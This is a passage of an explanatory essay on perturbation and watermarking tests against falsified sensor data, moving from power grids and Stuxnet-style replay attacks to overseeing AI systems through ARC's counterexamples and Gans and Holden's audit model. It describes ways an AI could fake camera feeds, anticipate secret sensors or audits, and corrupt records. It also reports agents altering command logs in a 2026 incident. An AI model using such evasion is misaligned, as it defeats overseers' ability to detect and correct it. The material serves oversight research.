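The effects of the commands are harder to conceal, because changing reactances shifts the power flows. An attacker who notices may become more cautious and try to learn the new settings before sending more false data. Some researchers have therefore designed hidden changes, which keep the flows the same so that the attacker won't notice. But a hidden change can't expose all false data. If the honest readings are the same before and after the change, they fit both H and H′, and so does any multiple of them. A tamperer who raised every reading by 10% would therefore pass the check both before and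 after the change.

### Using the change as a second check

The operator can also wait to change the reactances until something looks wrong. Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe a scheme in which a machine-learning detector continuously monitors the readings. If it raises an alarm, the operator changes the reactances and checks whether the next readings fit the new matrix. Genuine readings will fit, whatever made them look odd, while false data built for the old matrix probably won't. This second check filters out many of the detector's false alarms, and the operator changes the reactances less often than on a fixed schedule.

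This would help with the range check on the three meters, which accepted values between 8 and 12 and kept failing in a heatwave. Suppose all three meters read 12.5, and the operator raises the third meter's gain to 1.2. If the true value is 12.5, the readings become 12.5, 12.5 and 15, which are consistent with the new gain. If the true value is 10 and a tamperer has added 2.5 to each reading, they become 12.5, 12.5 and 14.5. With noise of 0.1, J is then about 14.5, which is high enough to raise an alarm. However, the second check never runs if the first one misses the attack.

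### Results from 2026

The 2024 survey called moving target defence a likely candidate for adoption by grid operators, but the detection rates published since then vary widely and still come from simulations. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a generative model, a kind of AI more often used to make images, to propose several good changes for each state of the grid instead of a single best one. They compared it with older methods on two simulated grids with devices on about a fifth of the lines, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

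| Method | Detection, 118-bus | Extra cost per hour, 118-bus | Detection, 300-bus | Extra cost per hour, 300-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakshminarayana and Yau | 95.7% | $5,300 | 94.1% | $18,600 |
| Xu and colleagues | 93.8% | $8,900 | 92.4% | $29,700 |
| Xiao and Weng | 98.5% | $1,700 | 97.3% | $5,400 |

The new method also took about 0.6 seconds per change on the smaller grid, compared with 19.5 seconds for Lakshminarayana and Yau's. About 6% of the new method's proposals were unworkable on that grid. Having several proposals helps when some devices are busy with their usual job of steering power. With a fifth of the devices unavailable, at least one of the new method's five proposals worked about 80% of the time, compared with about 25% for the older method's single change.

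A month later, Wu, Liu and Liu (2026) reported a much lower detection rate for a 118-bus grid in *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits*. They limited how often the operator could switch devices on and off, and looked for schedules that used as few devices as possible. With three of 16 devices active at a time, each changing its line's reactance by less than 13%, the hardest attack they tried was detected only about 13% of the time, again with a 5% false alarm rate. At another time of operation, switching on all 16 devices raised the predicted detection rate to only 11%.

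The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Xiao and Weng allowed changes of up to 50%, averaged their results over many attacks, and tested false data that moved the grid's voltages and angles by at least a tenth of their usual range. Wu and colleagues made small changes and reported the worst case for attacks that replaced readings in only one region. They note that their attacks barely altered the voltage at one targeted bus, so their low detection rate doesn't mean the defence would miss a severe attack. Still, an operator who wants to minimise disturbance to the grid is likely to get detection rates closer to 13% than to 98%.

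Operators can also change H by switching whole lines in and out of service. Haider, Nadeem and Rahman, in *Topology Switching as Proactive Agility Against Adversarial Cyberattacks*, simulated hourly switching among up to 24 layouts checked in advance. Without switching, the chi-square test detected none of their attacks. With it, the test detected 87.5% on a 39-bus grid and 91.7% on a 118-bus grid, while power losses rose by 5% to 10%. But only about 20% of the alarms on the smaller grid and 16% on the larger one came from real attacks. Taking lines out of service also reduces spare capacity. Haider et al. checked that the grid worked normally in each layout, but left operators to exclude layouts that couldn't survive the loss of another component.

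Another approach, which doesn't change the grid, is to shuffle the labels on the sensors' messages so that an attacker can't tell which reading belongs to which sensor. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) detected more than 93% of simulated attacks this way. On real-time test hardware, a shuffle took less than 18 milliseconds on average. Shuffling causes no power loss, but like encryption, it protects data only between the sensors and the control room.

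Most of these studies assume that the attacker keeps using the old matrix. Xiao and Weng also simulated an attacker who learns from past readings. Detection fell as the attacker gathered more readings, and it fell fastest under Lakshminarayana and Yau's method, which tends to choose nearly the same change whenever conditions are similar. It fell more slowly when the operator used the model's highest-scoring proposal, and more slowly still when the operator picked one of the proposals at random.

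## Secret test signals and challenge-response checks on sensors

An operator can also test the readings by adding a small random signal to the commands that drive the machinery, keeping its values secret, and checking whether the readings show its effect. Unlike altering a line's reactance, this doesn't change the equations that govern the system. Engineers first designed the test to catch replay attacks, in which a tamperer records normal readings and plays them back later.

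### Why replayed readings pass

The best-known replay attack is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. According to Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015), in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*, one version raised the pressure in the centrifuges and another made them spin erratically. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, report that Stuxnet hid the damage by recording the plant's sensor values for 21 seconds before each attack, then playing them in a loop to the alarm software and the control room during the attack.

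A loop that short can be detected because its noise repeats exactly every 21 seconds, which real noise doesn't do. A longer recording is harder to spot. Control software usually predicts each new reading from earlier readings and the commands it has sent, but replayed readings can also match those predictions.

Suppose software keeps a tank of liquid at a set temperature (the numbers here are invented). Let x be the deviation from the target in degrees. Half of any deviation survives to the next minute, the heater's command adds u degrees, and random disturbances w have a standard deviation of 1:

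xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ + wₜ₊₁

The software sets u to −0.5 times the latest reading. This cancels the surviving half of the deviation, so the software predicts a deviation of zero and treats any other reading as a residual. Suppose an attacker replays a recording in which a reading of 1.2 is followed by −0.4. The software reads 1.2, sends a command of −0.6, predicts zero and reads −0.4. The residual is −0.4, the same as when the recording was made, regardless of the tank's current temperature.

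More complicated controllers remember more than the last reading, so the start of a replay may conflict with what they expect. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the condition for this conflict to die out. Let B describe the effect of the commands on the state, L the rule that turns the estimated state into a command, and K how strongly the estimate responds to a new reading. The replay becomes undetectable if the matrix

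(A + BL)(I − KH)

is stable, meaning that multiplying by it again and again shrinks any vector to zero. The detection rate then falls to the false alarm rate. If the matrix is unstable, the conflict grows and the detection rate approaches 100%.

### Adding a watermark

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a way to catch the replays that this test misses. Engineers now call it physical watermarking, after the hidden marks that identify the owner of a film or image. At each time step, the software draws a random number δ from a normal distribution and adds it to the command. The distribution has a mean of zero, so on average the watermark doesn't push the system in either direction.

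The software includes δ in its prediction, so the residuals of genuine readings don't change. Replayed readings contain the response to an old watermark instead of the current one. In the tank, suppose the watermark added 0.5 on the day of the recording, which made the second reading 0.1 instead of −0.4. During the replay, the software draws a watermark of −0.7. It predicts −0.7 but receives 0.1, so the residual is 0.8.

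If the watermark has variance q, the replay raises the variance of the residuals from 1 to 1 + 2q. One q comes from the old watermark, which shouldn't be there, and the other from the new one, which is missing. The test adds up the squared residuals over a window of recent readings and compares the total with a chi-square threshold. In a system with m sensors, each time step adds m to this total on average when the readings are honest. Under replay it adds

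m + 2 tr(HᵀP⁻¹HU)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, P is the normal covariance of the residuals, and U measures how far the effects of the watermark build up in the system.

In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues compare the watermark to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends another as a challenge. A reply that contains the number must be fresh, because nobody could have recorded it before the number existed. In a watermarked system, the physical process responds to the watermark, so fresh sensor readings contain its effect.

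### What the watermark costs

A watermark makes control worse because the software deliberately disturbs the quantity it is supposed to hold steady. In the tank, the temperature's variance rises from 1 to 1 + q. The table shows how often the test would catch a replay at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Watermark variance | Rise in temperature variance | Caught with 10 readings | Caught with 50 readings | Caught with 200 readings |
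|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 12% | 25% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 81% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A weak watermark can still catch a replay if the operator can wait for enough readings. But at one reading a minute, 200 readings take more than three hours, and centrifuges under attack may fail before then.

Engineers usually measure control performance as a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. The watermark increases this sum in proportion to the watermark's variance, and the extra term 2 tr(HᵀP⁻¹HU) grows in the same proportion. The operator can therefore set a limit on the sum and efficiently compute the most detectable watermark within it. With several actuators (the devices that carry out the commands), there is always an optimal watermark that uses a single random number at each step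 and sends each actuator a fixed multiple of it.

Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a standard laboratory problem in which two pumps control the water level in two of four connected tanks. Without a watermark, the average test statistic stayed below the alarm threshold during a replay. A watermark that raised the control cost by 30% pushed the average above the threshold, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The control cost measures squared deviations rather than money, but a 30% increase is still a large sacrifice for a process that has to stay close to its target.

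The 2015 version of the scheme by Mo and colleagues improves detection in two ways for the same loss of control performance. First, each random number can depend partly on earlier ones, so the operator can concentrate the watermark at frequencies where the system responds strongly and control suffers little. Too much dependence would make the watermark predictable, so the designer limits it. Second, the detector uses the watermark's actual values. In the tank, a missing watermark of −0.7 should shift the residual by +0.7, so the detector checks whether the residuals follow the recent watermarks with the sign reversed. For a watermark variance of 0.25, this makes each reading about three times as informative, by the statistical measure that the 2015 design maximises.

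Others have tried to disturb control less by adding the watermark less often. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes a scheme that adds it only periodically. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limit the average number of times the software adds a watermark during normal operation, and find that the best policy sets two thresholds on the estimated probability of an attack. Another approach marks the sensor's output and removes the mark before the controller uses it. This leaves control unaffected but protects only the link between sensor and controller. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) replaces the independent noise with a randomly delayed copy of the estimated state. This may detect attacks better while disturbing control less, but it is much harder to analyse.

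### Sensors that invent their readings

An attacker who controls a sensor and knows the control rule and the physics can use a more sophisticated method than replaying a recording: simulate the tank with its own random noise and report the simulated readings. Without a watermark, no test on the readings can expose this, because the simulated noise is as plausible as the real noise.

Satchidanandan and Kumar extended watermarking to cover arbitrary false readings, under the name dynamic watermarking. After each reading, the software subtracts everything it can predict without the watermark. In the tank, an honest sensor leaves δ + w. The software then makes two checks on the long-run averages:

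1. After it also subtracts δ, the remainder should have the variance of the noise alone.
2. Before it subtracts δ, the remainder should have the variance of the noise and watermark together.

With a noise variance of 1 and a watermark variance of 0.25, various strategies give these results:

| What the sensor reports | Check 1 (should be 1) | Check 2 (should be 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| The true temperature | 1 | 1.25 |
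| A simulated tank without a watermark | 1.25 | 1 |
| A simulated tank with an invented watermark | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| The true fluctuations with their sign reversed | 2 | 1.25 |

The sensor's difficulty is that it sees only the sum δ + w and can't tell how much of it is watermark. Suppose it reports k times this sum plus some noise of its own with variance ν. To pass both checks it needs

1.25k² − 0.5k + 0.25 + ν = 1

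1.25k² + ν = 1.25

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives k = 1, and then ν = 0, so only the honest report passes. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove a similar result for every strategy, including nonlinear ones. Let v be the distortion the sensor adds to the apparent noise at each step. If the readings pass both checks, the average of v² over time must be zero. With suitable tests, this holds even when all the sensors are dishonest and cooperate.

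#### What the guarantee covers

The theorem assumes that the actuators apply the watermark, the sensors don't know it, the communication network is secure, and the linear model of the system and its noise is accurate. The version for several sensors also assumes that the sensors measure the whole state and that there are enough independent actuators to move it in every direction. If the noise isn't normally distributed, the watermark must have the same distribution and size as the noise, which raises the standard deviation of the disturbance by about 41%.

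An average of zero over unlimited time also allows a short burst of large errors. Satchidanandan and Kumar warn of a "sleeper agent" that behaves honestly for a long time before it attacks. They therefore suggest running the test on a moving window of readings, which brings back the tradeoff between quick detection and few false alarms. In their simulation, the watermark was as large as the noise. The sensor began reporting false readings at step 4,500, and the test statistic began to rise steadily at about that time.

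Even a single distortion can matter if the system has a long memory. The gap d between the reported and true values follows the rule

dₜ₊₁ = a·dₜ + vₜ₊₁

where a is the fraction of a deviation that survives each step. In the tank a is 0.5, so a false 8 degrees shrinks to 4, 2 and 1 unless the sensor keeps lying. The guarantee that reported values stay close to true ones therefore requires a to be less than 1 in size.

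On ARC's pressure plate, a = 1 because a weight stays on the plate until something moves it. The tamperer who adds a constant 20 grams after the diamond disappears therefore distorts only the step where the false 20 grams cancel the drop. The average of v² over time is still zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out this tampering.

Weerakkody and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks miss some false data of this kind, and propose changing the system as well. They attach an extra subsystem whose equations change at random at every time step and whose sensor readings depend on the original system's state. In the four-tank simulation, an attacker who knew the current equations could alter the water levels undetected, but one who knew only the distribution the software drew them from was easy to detect, even with a false alarm rate of one in ten million.

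### Switching off the sensor's own signal

Active sensors emit the signal that they measure. A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, and an ultrasonic rangefinder does the same with sound. An attacker can deceive an active sensor by transmitting a false echo, without touching the sensor or its data.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, extend PyCRA, their 2015 defence. The sensor switches off its transmitter at a random moment for a few milliseconds. The object it measures can only reflect, so the echo should die away, and any signal that remains must come from another source.

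An attacker who knows about the test will try to stop transmitting whenever the sensor does, but the attacker can't predict the moment, and no physical transmitter stops instantly. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, so PyCRA uses a model of the sensor to predict the fading echo and applies a chi-square test to the difference between the predicted and measured signals. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to disappear and the sensor's took about 15 times as long. The test still detected the attack because the model allowed it to separate the two signals.

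The researchers built a test rig around a magnetic encoder, which measures a wheel's speed from how its metal teeth disturb a magnetic field. Cars use these sensors in anti-lock brakes. In a simulation of a car braking on ice, a false reading from one rear wheel made the car slide off the road. In the physical experiments, a toothed ring from a Mazda produced a true signal of 71 hertz, while a second coil injected false signals from 60 to just over 400 hertz.

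Detection depended on how slowly the attacker reacted and how often the sensor took a reading:

| Task | Readings per second | Attacker's delay needed for reliable results |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 10,000 | 0.5 to 0.7 ms |
| Detect the attack | 30,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 ms |
| Identify the false frequencies | 10,000 and 30,000 | 10 to 15 ms in most cases |

The detection figures come from more than 30 experiments. Among the commercial coils the researchers surveyed, those strong enough to deceive the sensor took much longer than 0.2 milliseconds to switch off, so an attacker using one would probably be caught. More advanced attacks that also cancelled the true signal gave similar results, because the attacker's coil still had to switch off.

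Once the sensor has identified the false frequencies, it can ignore them and recover the true wheel speed. In the experiments, its estimate stayed stable throughout the attack. However, recovery only works if the attacker is about 20 times slower than detection requires at the lower sampling rate, and it's less clear that every practical coil is that slow.

Shoukry and colleagues also propose making the end of each silence hard to recognise. The transmitter comes back on weakly at first, so the attacker has to pick its signal out of the noise before resuming. Resuming too early reveals the attack, but waiting leaves the sensor with clean readings. In their analysis, halving the strength of the returning signal quadruples the attacker's delay. An attacker with a 1% chance of resuming too early in each test has at least a 63% chance of being caught within 100 tests.

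In a related experiment, PyCRA detected an eavesdropper who only listened to the exchange between an access card and its reader. An antenna close enough to pick up the exchange draws a little energy from the magnetic field. Over more than an hour of recordings, PyCRA detected the eavesdropper every time the antenna was that close.

### Secrecy, honest actuators and speed

Both watermarking and PyCRA fail if the tamperer learns the random signal in time. An attacker who controls a sensor and knows the watermark can add the right response to a made-up reading, and one who knows when a PyCRA test will begin can stop sending a false signal beforehand. Stuxnet had taken over the computers that sent commands to the centrifuges, so a watermark generated on those computers would not have been secret. PyCRA's random timing is easier to keep secret because it never needs to leave the sensor. In the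 PyCRA research, the attacker has no access to the sensor's hardware or software.

Dynamic watermarking depends on an honest actuator, because the actuator generates the watermark and checks the readings. A dishonest actuator could reveal the secret watermark to the sensors or ignore a failed check. If it left out the watermark without telling the operator, honest sensors would fail the check and the operator would suspect them instead of the actuator.

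The methods differ in how they limit a fast tamperer. Basic watermarking catches an attacker who plays a recording and doesn't respond to the new signal. According to Liu, Mo and Johansson, Rubio-Hernán and colleagues found that both the 2009 and 2015 schemes miss a more capable class of attacker, and proposed using several watermarks. Dynamic watermarking allows for sensors that respond immediately, because it relies on noise to hide the watermark from them. PyCRA depends on the attacker's delay, and Shoukry and colleagues expect detection to get worse as attackers build faster hardware, although physics sets a limit.

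All of these tests also need an accurate model, which is harder to maintain if a sensor's behaviour drifts with age or temperature.

PyCRA also assumes that the object is genuine. An overseer could adapt the test to a camera by switching off the only lamp in the vault at random moments. This would expose a screen showing a recorded diamond, because the screen would keep glowing, but it would not expose a glass replica, which would go dark just as the diamond would.

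## The argument for perturbation tests of AI systems, premise by premise

Power engineers know the equations of the grid they protect, and they usually assume that the attacker is an outsider. An overseer who tests an AI may have neither advantage. The argument for the test has the same four premises in both settings:

1. Some change makes an honest world and a tampered one respond differently.
2. The overseer can predict the honest response closely enough to tell a mismatch from noise.
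3. The machinery that makes the change obeys the overseer, and part of the record is beyond the AI's reach.
4. The AI cannot work out the right response and supply it in time.

If all of these hold, and mismatches rarely have innocent causes, then a mismatch reveals tampering.

The premises guard against false alarms and missed tampering. An overseer who predicts badly, or whose machinery moves the wrong lamp, will see a mismatch even when nothing is wrong. But if the fake diamond responds as a real one would, or the AI can adjust it in time, the overseer will see no mismatch even though the vault is empty. That can be worse than running no test, because the overseer will trust the cameras more.

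ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, by its founder Paul Christiano, describes ways such checks can fail. It is a reply to several researchers who had suggested using extra sensors and experiments to expose tampering. ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so anyone who proposes a method has to show that it can't fail. Christiano writes that he is "only claiming that these failures are possible", and he doesn't estimate how likely they are. His counterexamples show that an overseer can't assume a test will work, but they aren't evidence that it would usually fail.

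### Fakes that respond correctly

An overseer can expose a photograph of the diamond by moving a lamp. A glass replica would pass that test, but diamond conducts heat far better than glass, so the overseer could warm one side of the stone and time how quickly the other side warms up. Some perturbation will usually expose an ordinary fake, if the overseer knows which one to try.

Christiano imagines a fake without this weakness. The AI has covertly built many tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies that look the same from outside. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. No sensor in the room would reveal the replacement. This scenario is far-fetched, and it also requires that the overseer noticed nothing suspicious while the AI was building the machines.

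A more ordinary example is a power-grid bus with a single line, where no reactance change exposes false data. An overseer can therefore lack a useful perturbation just because of the system's layout, even if the tamperer isn't especially clever.

#### The Fermat test and the numbers that fool it

In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano compares the problem to a flaw in an old test for prime numbers. To test a number n, the Fermat test picks a random smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n and checks whether the remainder is a. Prime numbers always pass. With a = 2, for instance, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail. For example, 15 fails with a = 2 because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 can't be prime. If a number that isn't prime passes, a second random choice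 of a will usually catch it.

Carmichael numbers are the exception, because they aren't prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number with no repeated prime factors passes for every a if, for each of its prime factors p, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it through a series of coincidences, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

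Choosing the base a at random in the Fermat primality test resembles a surprise perturbation, since nobody can prepare for a particular value of a before it is chosen. Random choice doesn't help detect a Carmichael number such as n = 561, which is composite but satisfies a^n ≡ a (mod n) for every integer a.

Only seven Carmichael numbers lie below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so the Fermat test is reliable for numbers picked at random but much less reliable for numbers that somebody has searched for. Suppose a programmer asks for a prime above 3 whose digits add up to 12, and the program checks for primes by running the Fermat test with every possible a. Any number whose digits add up to 12 is divisible by 3, so no such prime exists, and the program will return 561 instead.

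Christiano worries that an AI could tamper in the same way. The AI searches for a plan that it predicts will make the cameras show a diamond. If plans that protect the diamond are rare and plans that fake it are common, the search will probably find a fake. In the worst case, the AI's predictions work like the Fermat test, and nothing in them distinguishes a real diamond from a staged one. The AI would then tamper without knowing it in any clear sense, which Christiano calls an extremely weird situation.

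ARC hoped to prove that this can't happen by showing that an efficient method can always tell two sufficiently different mechanisms apart. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One point in the claim's favour was that he knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could distinguish efficiently. Even the primes aren't a counterexample, because better tests exist. One is the Rabin–Miller test, which looks for a number other than 1 and −1 whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the number being tested. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67² is 4,489, which leaves 1. With a prime, only 1 and −1 could do that, so 561 isn't prime.

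However, the claim covers every possible computation, and Christiano thought that failing to find a counterexample to such a broad claim was weak evidence for it. Mathematicians also used the Fermat test for a long time before they found efficient tests without this flaw in the 1970s, and the old test doesn't show how to build the new ones. An AI could likewise learn to predict sensor readings without learning to tell real scenes from staged ones.

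The 20% is a guess about a general mathematical claim, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that perturbation tests work. An overseer only needs to distinguish untampered measurements from the kinds of tampering an AI would actually use. Christiano also thought that even if the general claim is false, people might be able to manage the problem for a long time, perhaps until AI systems were well beyond human ability.

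### Predicting what an honest world would do

Many jobs that people give to AI systems have nothing like the laws of optics that the vault's overseer can rely on, or the measurement model of a power grid. Suppose an AI runs a warehouse and reports how many parcels leave each day. The overseer secretly places 50 extra orders, which should raise the count by 50. But if the daily count normally varies by about 200, the overseer can't tell from one day's count whether those 50 are missing. The overseer would have to repeat the test on 144 days before the average response stood out from the noise by three standard deviations. Placing 600 extra orders would give the same confidence in a single day, but that day's test would cost much more and the AI would be more likely to notice it.

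A clear mismatch shows that the readings have stopped following the world, but not whether they were tampered with. A camera frozen by a loose cable fails the lamp test just as a looped recording does, so the overseer still has to find the cause.

How strongly an alarm indicates tampering also depends on how common tampering is. Suppose an AI tampers in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the test catches 90 of those 100.

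| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 90 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The 5% false alarm rate that most of the power-grid studies used would therefore be far too high for an overseer who punished the AI after every alarm. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, during training, a monitor that read the agents' code without their explanations misjudged 5.6% of valid solutions as cheating. It penalised roughly 86 clean solutions for every real exploit it caught.

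### Who makes the change, and who keeps the record

An overseer who orders a motor to move the lamp has to assume that the motor actually moves it. If the AI controls the motor, the AI gets the order first and can prepare the new picture before anything moves. Christiano adds that the AI might pretend to carry out an experiment while the person watching sees something completely different, or might even incapacitate the person.

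The overseer also can't learn anything by experimenting if the AI controls every sensor that could record the result and no action would repair any of them. Earlier writers called this a "delusion box".

One reply is that the overseer should use the same sensors and motors as the AI, so that an AI that corrupted them would damage its own ability to act. Christiano gives several reasons why this might not help. The AI may have built other tools, or copies of itself, and no longer need the original equipment. It may alter a camera feed in a way that misleads people but keeps the feed useful to the AI. It may also accept the damage, if tampering is worth more to it than being able to act.

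#### Hidden and hypothetical sensors

The overseer could also install extra sensors without telling the AI. Christiano discusses this idea for an AI that developers train to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers want the AI to report what it knows, but it could instead learn to predict what the cameras will show and give the answer a person looking at those pictures would give. Extra cameras would help only if the AI left them out of its predictions.

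The AI may be able to infer that secret sensors exist. It might notice them, or work out from the overseer's past behaviour where new ones are likely to be. It doesn't have to be right about every sensor, because it can prepare for any that might exist. Predicting what ten cameras will show may also take little more computation than predicting what one will, since all ten show the same room. A sensor that is merely secret therefore offers much weaker protection than one the AI can't alter.

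Some researchers suggested installing sensors at random places, training a model to predict any sensor's reading from its description, and then asking it about hundreds of imaginary sensors. Christiano sees two problems. First, the model has only ever made predictions about sensors that existed, so nobody knows what it will do when a description matches no real sensor. It may infer that something odd has happened to the data and predict accordingly. Second, if the AI in the vault tampers with every sensor it finds, it would have tampered with the imaginary ones too, so the correct prediction for an imaginary camera is the false picture.

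#### Records that survive

Economists reach a similar conclusion about records. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, October 2026) models an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and decides how much effort to spend hiding the unauthorised one. If erasing the evidence takes less effort than the violation is worth to the agent, no penalty or audit frequency will deter every agent, because no evidence remains on which to base a penalty.

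They apply this to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Some agents developed ways to make a record of computer commands show different actions from the ones they had taken, but the evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts that investigators observed. This is one case, and the agents had not set out to defeat a physical test, but it suggests that developers can still keep some records out of reach of very capable agents. *Truthgate* (2026), which warns that an AI judge "is only as good as what it reads", takes the same approach on a smaller scale by checking coding agents against a record that they can't edit.

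### Supplying the right answer in time

A power-grid operator who changes the reactances of the lines can expose false data built for the old values, but an attacker who learns the new values passes the test. A vault AI may learn of a change almost at once, because it has its own cameras, and it could redraw the false picture to match. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds between them, and modern video games redraw a whole scene in about half that time. The wheel-sensor tests that relied on an attacker's slow reactions worked with delays of less than a millisecond, so an overseer with ordinary cameras can rely much less on the AI reacting too slowly.

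The overseer could instead rely on surprise. In Gans and Holden's model, rare random audits can deter every kind of agent if the evidence survives, the penalty can be made as large as necessary, and the agent can't learn beforehand whether it faces an audit. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose cheating gains the agent 1 and the penalty for getting caught is 100. Auditing slightly more than 1% of runs then makes the expected penalty larger than the gain, but only if the agent can't tell which runs will be audited, because otherwise it could cheat on the rest.

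Now suppose the agent can find out in advance whether a run will be audited, which reduces its payoff by 0.2, and cheats only when there is no audit. If 1% of runs are audited, it gains about 0.79 per run on average. Increasing the penalty from 100 to a million makes no difference because the agent never incurs it. The overseer would have to audit at least 80% of runs to make this strategy unprofitable. Rare tests with severe penalties take few resources to run, but they are also the most vulnerable to an agent that checks for audits first.

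OpenAI's agents looked for ways to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers. According to Gans and Holden, the published description of the test led the agents to expect this check, but OpenAI's grader did not make it. Gans and Holden also show that, in general, stricter auditing can deter some agents but lower the share of cheats that the overseer catches, because agents that still cheat put more effort into hiding it.

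### Asking another AI to design the experiment

An overseer who can't think of a good perturbation might ask another AI for one. That AI could, for example, explain how to build an X-ray machine that shows that the room is empty.

Christiano points out that an AI rewarded for revealing that something is wrong could design an experiment that corrupts working sensors, and the corrupted readings would look like proof of a problem. If the AI can do this as easily in an untampered vault as in a tampered one, the result doesn't help the overseer tell them apart. The overseer could allow only experiments simple enough for a person to understand fully, but this sets a human experimenter against a very powerful manipulator, and there may be no simple experiment that exposes the problem.

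Revealing existing tampering may take fewer steps than creating new tampering. If so, the overseer could look for the shortest experiment that makes the vault look suspicious, and treat a short one as a warning. In Christiano's example of how this might go wrong, an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering leaves behind a fake that takes N steps to undo.

| N | Steps spent on tampering | Steps needed to undo and reveal it |
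|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 50 | 600 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 200 | 2,100 | 200 |

By the same formula, the shortest experiment that creates tampering from scratch in an honest vault takes a little more than 100 steps. A vault where the AI spent 200 steps on tampering looks much more suspicious than an honest one, because 10 steps are enough to expose it. At 1,100 steps, Christiano's own example, the two vaults look about equally suspicious. Beyond this point, the tampered vault looks safer than the honest one, and the most thorough tampering would get the best score, provided that the tampered vault's sensors are also harder to tamper with a second time.

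The example depends on how quickly the work of undoing a fake grows with the time the AI spends making it. If no fake ever took more than 50 steps to undo, the overseer's method would work however long the AI spent. Christiano argues only that nothing rules out his formula, not that real tampering follows it.

### Tampering that breaks under a small change

The overseer could change the AI's plan instead of changing the world. An AI that fakes a camera feed has to specify what the feed should show. With a slightly different version of the same plan, the feed might show something impossible, such as a diamond with its shadow on the wrong side. If the overseer alters a few steps and the predicted picture stops making sense, the original plan was probably tampering too. This argument assumes that hidden tampering closely resembles tampering that anyone could see.

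Christiano replies that some plans may have no near neighbours. In his extreme example, the AI first commits to a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that changes completely if any action changes. It also installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the code. If the overseer alters action 34,279, the AI shuts down and no tampering takes place. A more realistic cause is an unpredictable environment, in which a small change at step 17 affects what the AI can do at step 140.

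An overseer might reasonably be suspicious of any plan that fails when a single step changes. But some honest plans are fragile too, particularly for delicate work, so treating every fragile plan as suspicious would bring back the problem of innocent causes.

### Making tampering harder than the job

In all of these counterexamples, the AI can be as skilled at tampering as the argument requires. In practice, an AI trained on sensor readings will tamper only if that gets good readings more easily than doing the job. Christiano therefore considers hardening the sensors by installing many redundant ones, studying how somebody could corrupt them, and paying people to try. The sensors can be imperfect as long as tampering with them is harder than protecting the diamond.

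He finds this more plausible than it may sound. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. The overseer can also use other AI systems to design sensors and look for weaknesses, so people wouldn't have to outwit a smarter AI on their own. It would be enough for the overseer to decide afterwards whether a particular set of recorded actions and readings could be the result of tampering, and to reject anything odd that an honest AI could have avoided. This doesn't require a sensor that reliably detects every kind of tampering.

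Failed tampering attempts help detection because they can leave evidence. Suppose a tamperer has a 90% chance of deceiving each sensor, and the chances are independent. It then has a 73% chance of deceiving three sensors at once, but only about a 4% chance of doing so in all of ten attempts. The chances may not be independent, though, since a method that works on one camera probably works on others of the same make. An AI that can predict its own failures will also wait for a better opportunity.

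Christiano has two reservations about relying on hardened sensors. First, if a reading is whatever number ends up in a file in a data centre, an AI that took over the data centre could write anything it liked, however good the cameras were. Second, he finds it frightening to imagine a world in which the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power prevents it. One mistaken assumption or outside shock might upset that balance. Developers could keep an AI working well for years by improving the sensors step by step, until it abruptly became able to defeat them all.

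A more modest aim is to harden sensors until an AI can't corrupt them by accident. Successful tampering would then require deliberate effort, and an AI making that effort presumably distinguishes tampering from doing the job. An overseer might be able to detect that distinction. Christiano regards this last step as the main obstacle, because an AI could conceivably propose working plans without separating the honest ones from the rest.

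### What happens if developers train against the test

An overseer with a working test could run it on a finished AI, and could also use it during training, penalising the AI each time it fails. The penalties might teach the AI not to tamper, or to tamper in ways that pass the test.

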